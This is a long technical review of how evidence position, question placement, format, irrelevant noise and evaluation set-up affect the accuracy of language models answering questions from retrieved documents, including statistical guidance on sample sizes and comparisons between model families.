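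The order of facts could matter in RAG systems because search programs rank passages by how well they match the question. The question about Orth contains her name but not the institute's, so a search program will probably rank the passage about her above the one about the institute. Putting the best match first would then put the facts in reasoning order, and reversing the list would put them in the opposite order. Cuconasu and colleagues found that reversing the search results did no harm, but most of their questions needed only one fact, so their experiment hardly tested whether the order of facts matters.

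### Where the question stands

Most tests put the question after the documents. If the question also appears before them, a transformer can relate each passage to it as it processes the passage. Liu and colleagues tried this in 2023. According to Baker and colleagues, repeating the question solved the lookup task with pairs of random strings but had little effect on how well models answered questions about documents.

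Repetition could matter more for state-space models, which don't attend to earlier tokens. They process the text once, from start to finish, and carry forward a fixed-size summary. If the question comes only at the end, the model processes the documents with no indication of which information to keep. Behera and colleagues tested three placements on a state-space model with 200 questions. The table shows how many more points the model scored with the gold document at the start or the end than in the middle.

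| Place of the question | Advantage of the start | Advantage of the end |
|---|---|---|
| After the documents | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Before the documents | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Before and after | 10.3 | – |

When the question appeared only at the top, the advantage of placing evidence at the end almost disappeared. The last document was now the farthest from the question, so this result would make sense if evidence is easier to use when it is close to the question. But the first document, now the closest, gained only 2 points.

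With the question on both sides, the first document had a large advantage. The appendix doesn't give the accuracy at each position for these variants, so it is unclear whether the model got better with evidence at the start or worse with evidence in the middle. It is also unclear whether the model could still do the task when the question came only at the top. If it mostly failed, scores would be low at every position and would differ less. Other estimates from 200 questions in the same study have margins of about 4 to 6 points either way, so the rise to 10.3 is probably not due to chance.

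*Lost in the Noise* varied the position of the question in prompts that contained noise, and shows the results only in a chart. Unrelated chat history did the most harm when it came after the question, because models tended to answer the last message instead. The paper's description of the results for documents is unclear. It reports a drop in performance when the documents come before the question, but its explanation, that the model seems to lose track of the question while reading them, would make sense only if they came after it. The paper recommends putting the question last.

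This is good advice when the prompt contains other requests that a model could mistake for its task, like the filler problems in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. For a prompt that contains only documents and one question, these experiments give much less support for any particular placement. They used a state-space model and models from 2023, and their results conflict on whether repeating the question matters.

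### Format

The facts about Orth could appear in prose, a Markdown list, XML, a table or JSON, which stores data as labeled fields. In a long table, the entry "Bergen" may be thousands of tokens below its heading, "City", so the parts of a single fact are far apart. JSON usually repeats the label next to every value, which keeps each fact together but makes the prompt longer. A fair comparison of formats would keep the facts and their order the same and test whether the extra tokens alone change the score.

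Some experiments that appear to compare formats also change the information. Baker and colleagues replaced their documents with short summaries or with triples, which reduce a fact to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marlow Institute – located in – Bergen". On MuSiQue questions that need two documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap between the best and worst positions shrank from 18.1 points with full documents to 9.1 with summaries and 8.8 with triples.

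Accuracy varied less with position when summaries or triples replaced the full documents, but it also fell almost everywhere. Accuracy at the best position was 56.2% with full documents, 41.1% with summaries and 34.7% with triples. Other models had produced the summaries and triples, and probably left out some of the facts. The position of a missing fact can't matter, so lost evidence may explain part of the flatter curve. The shorter versions also cut the documents from an average of 85 words to 32 and 35, so length changed along with format.

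Liu Hung Ming (2026), in *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance*, kept the format the same and added guidance. The model received a JSON file with 119 categories of skills and had to choose the right one for each of 20 tasks. Many of the categories were decoys with names similar to the right ones. The model chose correctly for 13 tasks with the plain file, and for all 20 when the file began with an index and the instructions included rules for choosing.

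The rules named seven categories that are easy to confuse with decoys, and at least three of these were correct answers in the test. The gain could therefore come from these hints rather than from the placement of the index. The test also had only 20 tasks, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work on another file.

The prompt template can matter too. In tests by Behera and colleagues, a transformer did better when the evidence came at the start of the prompt, but a different template almost removed this advantage. That is a reason for caution about tests that use a single template, although the drop of 6.5 points is close to the margin of error for 200 questions.

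These experiments show that rewriting or annotating the evidence can change the answers. None of them presents the same facts in two formats with everything else equal, so they give no reason to prefer JSON to Markdown, or a table to prose.

### Shuffling the surrounding text

The arrangement of the text around the evidence may matter too. Chroma made two versions of each haystack, one with the sentences of the essays or research papers in their original order and one with them all shuffled at random. Both versions had the same words, so only the flow of ideas differed.

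All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with the original, for every combination of needle and haystack. Chroma had reason to expect the opposite, because a needle that interrupts a coherent argument should stand out, while in shuffled text every sentence is out of place. Chroma gives the averages only in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

Chroma suggests that the structure of a text may influence how a model applies attention, and admits that it has no definitive explanation. As it stands, this suggestion doesn't predict whether coherent text should help or hurt. More specific explanations make predictions that one can check against the other results:

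- **Shuffling breaks up competing passages.** An essay may discuss writing for a whole page, and that page could distract from a needle about writing advice. Shuffling spreads its sentences out. But then shuffling should help little when the needle and the haystack are on different topics, and Chroma found the benefit there too.
- **Shuffling weakens position bias.** In a related test with the same haystacks, Chroma found no notable difference between eleven needle positions, so there was little bias to weaken.
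- **Coherent sentences compete for attention.** In an essay, neighboring sentences help to explain each other, so the model may direct more attention to those links and less to the needle. This fits the result, but Chroma didn't measure attention. Shuffling whole paragraphs would be a useful test, because it keeps most links between neighboring sentences. If this explanation is right, it should help much less than shuffling sentences.
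- **The model notices the needle but disregards it.** A sentence that clearly doesn't belong in an essay may look like an error. In that case, models should more often reply that the text doesn't contain the answer when the haystack is coherent. Chroma's comparison of the two haystacks doesn't separate such replies from other errors.

The last two explanations remain possible. A more general explanation, that unnatural filler is easier for models to ignore, doesn't fit the earlier results on length, in which blank or repetitive filler made some models perform much worse.

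Shuffling also wouldn't improve real prompts. Chroma's needle is one sentence that makes sense alone, but a clause in a contract may depend on a definition in the sentence before it. Shuffling would separate the two, destroying the evidence as well as the distraction.

### One question in four layouts

The question about Orth's employer can show how these comparisons work in practice. Suppose a prompt has ten passages of equal length, eight of which are irrelevant. The tester keeps those eight in the same order and uses four layouts:

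| Layout | Passage about Orth | Passage about the institute | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5th | 6th | After the passages |
| B | 6th | 5th | After the passages |
| C | 2nd | 9th | After the passages |
| D | 5th | 6th | Before and after the passages |

One question can't show much, so the tester would need several hundred of the same kind. The model should also answer them correctly when it gets only the two facts, and incorrectly when it gets no passages. The six possible comparisons are then:

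| Pair | What a difference in accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| A and B | The order of the facts matters. |
| A and C | Scattering matters, or the facts are in better or worse positions. |
| A and D | Repeating the question matters. |
| B and C | Order, distance or position matters, but not which. |
| B and D | Order or the repeated question matters, but not which. |
| C and D | Distance, position or the repeated question matters, but not which. |

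To interpret the difference between A and C, the tester needs two more layouts, one with both facts together near the start and one with both together near the end. If their average score is as low as C's, the positions of the facts explain the loss. If C's score is clearly lower, the distance between the facts also lowers the score.

The last three pairs can also mislead when the scores are equal. If swapping the facts and separating them each lower the score by 8 points, B and C will have the same score, and a tester who compares only those two might conclude that layout doesn't matter. Comparing each with layout A reveals both losses. It still doesn't show what happens when the facts are both swapped and far apart, which could lower the score by 16 points, or by more if each change makes the other harder to handle. Testing that would take another layout, with the institute in 2nd place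 and Orth in 9th.

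## How can the set-up of a test create or hide an effect?

Even a comparison that changes only one thing can mislead if the rest of the set-up keeps the model from answering properly. The clearest example is the finding that irrelevant documents can make a model more accurate, which contradicts most noise tests.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested four small open models on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. Each prompt contained random Wikipedia passages, then the gold document, then the question. It told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to respond "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software stopped every answer after 15 tokens. To save memory, the team ran the models at 4-bit precision, which rounds their parameters heavily.

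MPT-7B's accuracy rose from 21.5% with the gold document alone to 29.3% with four random passages added. Llama 2 rose from 56.4% to 58.6% with 14 passages, and Phi-2 from 44.4% to 46.1% with two. Any number of random passages lowered Falcon-7B's accuracy. The order also mattered, as Llama 2 scored only 35.3% when the gold document came first and 14 random passages separated it from the question.

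The gains of up to 35% in the paper's summary are relative and come from a more realistic test, in which Llama 2 received four search results instead of the gold document. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Adding Reddit posts instead raised it to 27.9%, and even strings of random words raised it to 26.3%.

Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention may concentrate on too few tokens when the prompt is short, and that random text spreads it out again. They measured a threefold increase in the spread of attention, but leave the explanation open. MPT-7B answered 12.1% of the questions correctly closed-book and only 21.5% with a short passage that contained the answer, so something other than noise was limiting its score.

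### Repairing the set-up step by step

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with Llama 2 and MPT-7B and got the same pattern. They then changed the set-up step by step, always keeping the gold document next to the question.

They first ran the models at higher precision and concluded that the effect persisted. Their figures support this for MPT-7B, whose score rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages, but not for Llama 2, which scored 60.9% with the gold document alone and at most 53.6% with random passages. When the team later ran Llama 2 at higher precision with different software, it scored about 61% with or without 14 random passages.

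Next they gave the original prompt to newer models. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 all did best with the gold document alone. Llama 3 appeared to benefit from noise, rising from 14.6% with the gold document alone to 68.7% with 12 random passages.

Llama 3 lost the 85 points mostly because 73.6% of its answers were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". For a question about the number of death row inmates in the US, the gold passage contained the answer, 2,718, but Llama 3 produced a blank to fill in, followed by a request to extract the answer. Nearly all the placeholder answers (98.5%) were wrong, which accounts for about 72 of the 85 points.

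Llama 3 was trained for chat using a chat template, which has markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The original prompt didn't have these markers, and the model apparently continued it as if it were a form. Mazuryk and colleagues don't explain why the model did this less often when the prompt had additional documents.

They then added the chat template, raised the output limit from 15 to 100 tokens, and replaced the instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each step. The last two rows are alternatives, both with the template and the higher limit.

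| Set-up | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random added | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Instruction without a length limit or "NO-RES" | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Softer instruction with "Unsure about answer" | 77.3 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 79.8 |

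For Llama 3, the chat template alone changed the measured effect of noise from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 32. With the template, models began to answer in full sentences. A response might start with "The answer can be found in Document", give the document's number and title, and reach the 15-token limit before giving the requested answer. Among Llama 3's wrong answers, 46.0% were cut off with the gold document alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages, so the noise appeared to do great harm.

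The higher limit removed most of that harm, but random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy by 14 points, far more than in the original experiment. With the gold document alone, 51.7% of Llama 2's wrong answers contained "NO-RES", even though the answer was in the prompt. Without the "NO-RES" option in the instruction, both models did much better with the gold document alone, and random passages lowered their accuracy by about 2 points.

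In the original set-up, random passages mostly changed how often Llama 3 produced an unusable answer, which is a poor measure of how well it read the evidence. With the first repaired instruction, 14 random passages lowered the accuracy of all five models tested by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Random documents caused similarly small losses in other noise tests.

### What the reproduction leaves open

One exception remained after the repairs. Under the softer instruction, Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% with the gold document alone to 78.4% with 14 random passages. If the test used all 10,000 questions, as the original did, that gain is larger than chance would produce. The softer instruction again lets the model avoid answering, and all five models scored lower with it. Qwen2.5 may have avoided answering less often when the prompt contained more documents. This is a guess, because Mazuryk and colleagues analyzed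 error patterns only for the two Llama models.

They also didn't try the repaired prompt on MPT-7B, which had the largest gain in the original experiment with gold documents. They didn't repeat the test with real search results under the new conditions either, and that test was the source of the 35% figure. The same faults probably explain those gains, but nobody has shown this directly.

The repaired scores may be somewhat too high. A response counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, and 100 tokens are enough to copy most of a 100-word passage. A model could therefore get full credit by copying the right passage without identifying the answer. This would overstate the models' ability to extract answers, but it wouldn't obviously favor prompts with or without noise.

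### Controls that catch such errors

Like Xia's ratio, any test needs a floor (the score without the evidence) and a ceiling (the gold-only score), because an effect can only show up between them. Behera and colleagues measured a floor of 9.5% and a ceiling of 65.0% for one model on 200 questions, which leaves about 55 points for position to affect. The smallest transformer they tested had a ceiling of only 0.9%, so its position curve was bound to be flat. Two other models scored 100% at every depth on a simple needle test, which could also hide a bias.

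Llama 3's results show that the score without noise, which serves as the ceiling, can itself be faulty. If a model scores much higher with noise than without it, the tester should read the wrong answers before looking for an explanation in the model's attention. One quick check is to count the answers that reach the length limit. In the run with 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues found that only 5 of 6,500 answers from one model and 18 of 6,500 from the other reached the limit of 20 tokens, so cut-off answers can't explain their results.

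The distractors should stay fixed because some distract models much more than others. When Behera and colleagues changed only the order of the distractors, average accuracy varied by up to 2.3 points, about as much as the entire position gap of some recent models. The total length should also match across conditions, since a longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself.

Tests need several wordings of the instruction because a single sentence can shift scores more than the effect under study. With the gold document alone, Qwen2.5 scored 87.1% under one of the repaired instructions and 76.1% under the other, and a developer might plausibly write either. If an effect appears under only one of them, the wording may be the cause.

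The scorer needs checking too. In one of the reproduction's examples, the question is who the Yellow Rose of Texas is named after, and the accepted answer is Emily D. West. The gold passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for West. The model answered "Emily Morgan", followed by "NO-RES", and the scorer marked it wrong.

Zhou and colleagues had people label 450 outputs and compared these labels with those of their automatic scorer. The labels differed for 26 outputs, 12 of them because of alternative names or formatting. The scorer was least reliable for outputs it classified as containing neither the true answer nor the planted one. Of 150 such outputs, 15 actually contained one of the two. Such errors distort a comparison most when they are more common in one condition than in another, for instance because longer prompts lead to longer answers.

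Two further controls test the procedure as a whole. In the first, the tester makes a change that should have no effect. Behera and colleagues moved a sham gold document through the prompt and found a primacy effect of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −3.3 to 4.3. In the second, the tester uses a task known to produce an effect. The same team found a difference of 38 points between the edges and the middle on a lookup task with paired strings, so their procedure could detect a large position effect.

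### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a tester tries every combination of three kinds of noise, five positions and two layouts. That makes 30 versions of the prompt for each question, or 32 with the floor and the ceiling. With 200 questions, the model has to answer 6,400 prompts, but any comparison between two of the 32 versions still rests on only 200 questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question. Miller's formulas are for comparing two models, but they work equally well for two positions. Suppose that moving the evidence from the start to the middle loses the correct answer on a share $b$ of the questions and gains it on a share $c$. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error over $n$ questions is approximately

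$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If the move loses 12% of the answers and gains 8%, accuracy falls by 4 points. With 200 questions,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.08 - 0.04^2}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to either side, so it runs from about −2 to +10 points. Because that range includes zero, the tester can't say whether the move did any harm. For the interval to exclude zero, 1.96 standard errors must be less than 4 points, which takes about 480 questions.

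Even with 480 questions, about half of all tests will miss a true difference of exactly 4 points, because by chance they will measure a smaller one. For an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference, the tester needs about 970 questions, or some 31,000 prompts for the full design.

Comparing each question's results under the two conditions reduces the number of questions a test needs. If accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, a tester who does this needs about 480 questions for the 95% confidence interval around the drop to exclude zero. A tester who compares only the two averages, as if they came from different questions, needs about 1,040.

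The number of questions needed also depends on how many answers change in total. If the move turns 5% of the answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the difference is again 4 points, but 140 questions are enough to exclude zero. Readers can't judge the difference between two accuracies if a study reports only those accuracies, because they don't show how many answers changed.

Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests whether models choose a different label when the list of labels is reversed, and runs the same prompt twice as a baseline. For three of the ten models, 13% to 16% of answers differed between identical runs. For six models, reversing the list changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did. For the other four, random variation was large enough to hide any such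 effect.

A tester can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example by Miller, asking each question twice cut the variance of the score by a third. More repeats could cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Many tests instead turn off the randomness in the model's output. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study that setting. A question the model got right 60% of the time may then come out right every time, and one it got right 40% of the time may always come out wrong, so the score can be just as uncertain as before.

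Margins of error can also easily come out too small. The 32 prompts for one question are not independent observations, because a hard question tends to be hard in all of them. Questions about the same passage are not independent either. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Behera and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping all ten positions of a question together when they calculate their intervals.

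A test with many conditions is also more likely to find an effect by chance. Thirty prompts make 435 pairs, and about 22 of them would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if the choice of prompt had no effect. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyzes a public ranking of models. After correction for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant.

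The best protection is to choose a few comparisons in advance and test them on fresh questions. Behera and colleagues set aside 1,855 of their 2,655 questions for this purpose. They haven't used those questions yet and describe their results so far as exploratory.

### Why the gap between best and worst is never zero

Many position studies report the gap between the best and the worst of five positions. This gap can't be negative, so chance errors in it don't cancel out, and it will usually be above zero even if position has no effect. Similarly, the highest of five dice rolls will almost always beat the lowest, although no die is better than the others.

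The size of the chance gap depends on how many answers change between positions. Suppose position has no effect on average, but a share $f$ of the answers differs between any two positions, with as many gained as lost. If the changes are otherwise random, the expected gap is

$$\text{expected gap} \approx 2.33\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

The factor 2.33 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the highest and lowest of five random values from a bell curve. The table gives the expected gap in percentage points for a model with no position bias.

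| Answers that differ between two positions | 200 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

Most of the English gaps that Li and colleagues found with 500 questions were between 2 and 3 points. If about a tenth of the answers changed when the position changed, chance alone would produce gaps of that size. The study doesn't report this share, so the gaps may reflect a small bias or none. Averaging the gaps over languages doesn't remove this uncertainty, because chance inflates each one. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 9.8 points in Spanish is far too large for this explanation.

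A tester can find out how large a gap chance alone produces by shuffling the scores. For each question, a program randomly reassigns the five scores to the five positions, then recalculates the gap. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. The tester can instead choose one difference in advance, such as primacy, which averages zero when there is no bias because it can be negative.

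The opposite mistake is to conclude that position doesn't matter because the interval includes zero. In the example with 200 questions, the interval from −2 to +10 also includes serious losses. To show that an effect is negligible, the tester has to set a limit beforehand on how large a negligible effect can be, then check that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests like this. If the limit is 3 points and a fifth of the answers change between positions, such a test needs about 850 questions, even when the measured difference is zero.

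## How do results differ between model families and reasoning modes?

When a study compares position bias in two models, its estimate of the difference between them is less certain than its estimate for either model. The cause of the difference is also hard to identify, because two models rarely differ in only one respect. The most careful comparison so far is between model architectures.

### Transformers and state-space models

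A transformer can attend directly to any earlier token, while a state-space model compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Behera and colleagues tested whether this difference affects where models use evidence best. They compared the transformer Pythia with two versions of Mamba, a state-space model. All three models were small and trained on the same dataset. Each answered 800 questions with the gold document in each of ten positions. The table shows how many more points each model scored with the gold document at the start or the end than in the middle, with 95% intervals in brackets.

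| Model | Advantage of the start | Advantage of the end | Score without the gold document (%) | Score with gold only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (transformer) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) | 9.1 | 64.0 |
| Mamba | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) | 11.5 | 61.5 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) | 12.8 | 61.9 |

All three models did better with evidence at the end than in the middle, but only Pythia, the transformer, also gained from evidence at the start. Mamba-2 did slightly worse with evidence at the start than in the middle. The three models have similar scores with and without the evidence, so the Mamba models had about as much room as Pythia to show a start advantage. Behera and colleagues compared the models question by question and found that the start advantage was 5.3 points smaller in Mamba than in Pythia, and 7.0 points smaller in Mamba-2.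 The choice of questions alone would produce differences that large in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

The training text doesn't seem to be the cause. A Mamba model trained on a different collection had a different overall accuracy, but its start advantage differed by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Model size has a limited effect. Of five pairs of transformers and state-space models of similar size, the two smallest showed no difference in start advantage, but those models could hardly do the task. In the three larger pairs, the transformer's start advantage was 5.3 to 6.9 points greater.

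These models also differ in their number of layers and in how they encode position, so the result doesn't show that attention alone creates the start advantage. Behera and colleagues did find that their transformers' start advantage was related to how much attention went to the first tokens, but both changed with model size, which could explain the relationship.

#### Why two separate tests don't show a difference

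A closer comparison uses two 8-billion-parameter models from Nvidia. They have the same training data, tokenizer and number of layers, but one is a pure state-space model and the other is a hybrid with some attention layers. If attention creates the start advantage, the hybrid should have a larger one.

The hybrid's start advantage was 2.7 points (interval 0.8 to 4.7), and the pure model's was 0.8 points (interval −0.9 to 2.4). Only the hybrid's interval excludes zero, but this doesn't show that the attention layers made the difference, because each interval compares a model with zero and not with the other model. For example, if both margins of error were 1.9 points, an advantage of 2.0 points would be significant and one of 1.8 would not, although the two are almost the same.

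The right test is on the difference itself, which is 1.9 points. Its margin has to include the uncertainty of both estimates. The two intervals correspond to standard errors of about 0.99 and 0.84 points, and if the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.84^2} \approx 1.30$$

That gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The interval that Behera and colleagues calculated question by question has almost the same width, from −0.6 to 4.4. It includes zero, so the hybrid's start advantage may be larger or the same. The hybrid's end advantage was 2.8 points smaller, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

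If the true difference in the start advantage is 1.9 points, a test on the 1,855 questions that the team has set aside would have about a 60% chance of detecting it.

Behera and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-H-8B, another hybrid. All three had a start advantage, ranging from 4.1 to 7.6 points. Nemotron-H-8B consists mostly of state-space layers, so such a model can have a start advantage too, but the three models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

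### Commercial models, small open models and search agents

The misleading rate, the share of known answers that a model replaces with a planted one, varies much more between groups of models than position bias does. Zhou and colleagues tested seven large commercial models, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four search agents, which are models trained through reinforcement learning to look things up before answering. In this test the agents couldn't search, and all fifteen systems received prepared passages. The table gives the averages on TriviaQA over the three positions of the planted answer. The strict instruction is to trust the documents, and the soft one lets the model prefer its own knowledge.

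| Group | Misleading rate, strict (%) | Misleading rate, soft (%) | Accuracy with true passages, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models | 21.9 | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| Small open models | 37.0 | 24.5 | 79.0 |
| Search agents | 48.0 | 37.6 | 83.2 |

The search agents adopted planted answers about as often under the soft instruction as the small open models did under the strict one. They were also about 4 points more accurate than the small open models when the passages were true. Training that taught the search agents to rely on documents could explain both results, but Zhou and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the groups differ in more than their training. The groups ranked in the same order on HotpotQA, where they adopted planted answers 25.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time under the strict instruction.

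The ranking is less certain because each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly closed-book. For a weaker model, these may be mostly questions about famous facts, and those answers should be harder to change. But some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses, which any document could change.

The medical questions show how large the second effect could be. They are multiple-choice, and Llama-3-8B got 412 of the 1,000 Chinese ones right closed-book, while GPT-5.6 got 874. If each question has four options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, Llama would have known about 216 answers and guessed the other 196 correctly, so nearly half of its "known" answers would be luck. For GPT-5.6, the share would be about 5%. Llama's misleading rate was 48.9% on the Chinese questions and 41.7% on the English ones, where it got 583 right and would have guessed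 fewer of them. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two languages had different questions. Lucky guesses should be much rarer on TriviaQA because its questions have no answer options.

One solution is to compare models only on questions that all of them know. Zhou and colleagues did this for two small models in their separate run with 500 questions. Llama-3-8B knew 338 of the answers, Qwen3-8B knew 259, and both knew 232. Llama's gap between the strict and soft instructions was 14.0 points on all the questions it knew and 17.7 points on the shared questions, while Qwen's gap barely changed. Changing the subset can therefore move a result by several points. This is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point difference between the commercial and small open models on TriviaQA, but nobody has repeated the check for all fifteen systems.

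Smaller differences within a group are less reliable. On TriviaQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average strict rate of 15.9% and GPT-5.6 had 20.3%. The two were almost equal on HotpotQA (21.6% and 21.2%) and SearchQA (16.1% and 15.6%). A claim that one of them resists false documents better would depend on which questions the tester chose.

### Size and family in fact-checking

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (February 2026) compares five open models from two families under the same conditions. Each model had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The evidence was placed at one of eleven depths in an unrelated encyclopedia passage about llamas, and the total length was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens.

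The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS, the dataset on which the evidence helped most. The last two columns show the lowest score across the four lengths. The claims were balanced between the two labels, so guessing would get about 50%.

| Model | Claim only (%) | Claim and evidence, no filler (%) | Evidence at the start, worst length (%) | Evidence in the middle, worst length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
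| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 76 | 56 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 81 | 79 | 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 80 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 83 | 71 |

With the evidence in the middle, the three smallest models scored close to chance, and worse than they did with no evidence. The two larger models kept at least part of the benefit of the evidence. Size evidently helps within a family, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B were both steadier than their 8B versions. But size isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-32B scored higher than Llama-3.1-70B when the evidence was in the middle, despite having less than half as many parameters.

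Position effects are harder to measure on the other two sets of claims, because the evidence helped less. Even without filler, it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only 1 point on HOVER and 3 points on ClimateFEVER. The average scores of both Qwen3 models also dipped at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Neither length nor position alone explains this dip, so the figures for the worst length may partly reflect something specific to that condition.

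Ebrahimzadeh and Salili compared smaller models from four developers, using much longer prompts with invented facts in a single paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found the facts almost every time at every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was halfway through the prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 drew the right conclusion only about half of the time when the facts were in the middle. These averages cover prompts up to each model's maximum length, which was far longer for Gemini than for DeepSeek, so Gemini's consistent accuracy is more impressive. The results may not hold for these developers' larger models.

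### Declining to answer or guessing

Two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, one by reporting that it found no answer and the other by giving a wrong one. In Chroma's test with four distractors, Claude models gave the fewest made-up answers and GPT models gave the most, often with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in particular tended to respond that the text contained no answer when they were uncertain.

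The same pattern lowered the Claude models' scores on questions about long chat histories. Chroma tested each model on 306 prompts of about 113,000 tokens, and on short versions with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens each. Every model did better on the short versions, but the gap was largest for the Claude models, mostly because they so often declined to answer on the long ones. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored lower on the long prompts than older Claude models.

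Whether that makes them worse depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right, declines 35 and gets 5 wrong, while model B gets 70 right and 30 wrong. B has higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, A scores 55 and B scores 40. The two tie when the penalty is 0.4 points, and A is ahead at any higher penalty. Most noise and position tests report only accuracy, which scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

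How often models decline to answer also depends on the instruction. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked their models both questions that the text answered and questions that it didn't. One version of the prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supported. The other also told the model to reply "Not mentioned" when the text had no answer, and not to make anything up. The table shows the results at each model's maximum prompt length.

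| Model | Facts found, no warning (%) | Facts found, warning (%) | No invented answer, no warning (%) | No invented answer, warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 97 | 86 | 86 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 | 72 | 73 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 67 | 78 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 87 |

Without the one-sentence warning in the prompt, GPT-5 mini invented answers to more of the unanswerable questions than any other model, which agrees with Chroma's result. With the warning, it invented the fewest, but its score fell by 17 points on questions about facts in the text and from 88% to 68% on questions that required a conclusion. The warning made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT models' tendency to guess therefore depends on the instructions and is not a fixed trait.

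### Does reasoning reduce position bias?

In reasoning mode, a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This could help with badly placed evidence, since the model can restate the relevant passage near its answer. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are "nearly immune" to position bias.

For evidence in documents, the conclusion that reasoning reduces position bias rests on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, tested with one gold document among 19 randomly chosen ones. Li and colleagues' chart shows flatter curves for reasoning mode but gives no numbers. Without reasoning, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged only about 4 points in both models, so there was little bias to remove.

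Their multiple-choice experiment is stronger evidence that written reasoning can reduce a position effect. They put the correct option in the same position for every question in a large English test, did this for each position from A to D, and measured how much accuracy changed. They then added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which makes a model write out reasoning even when reasoning mode is off.

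| Model | Gap with a direct answer (points) | Gap with step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrank for six of the eight models on a test of about 14,000 questions, so chance explains very little of this. But the options are short and close to the question. Preferring the letter A is a different problem from missing a document in the middle of a long prompt, and reasoning might fix one without fixing the other.

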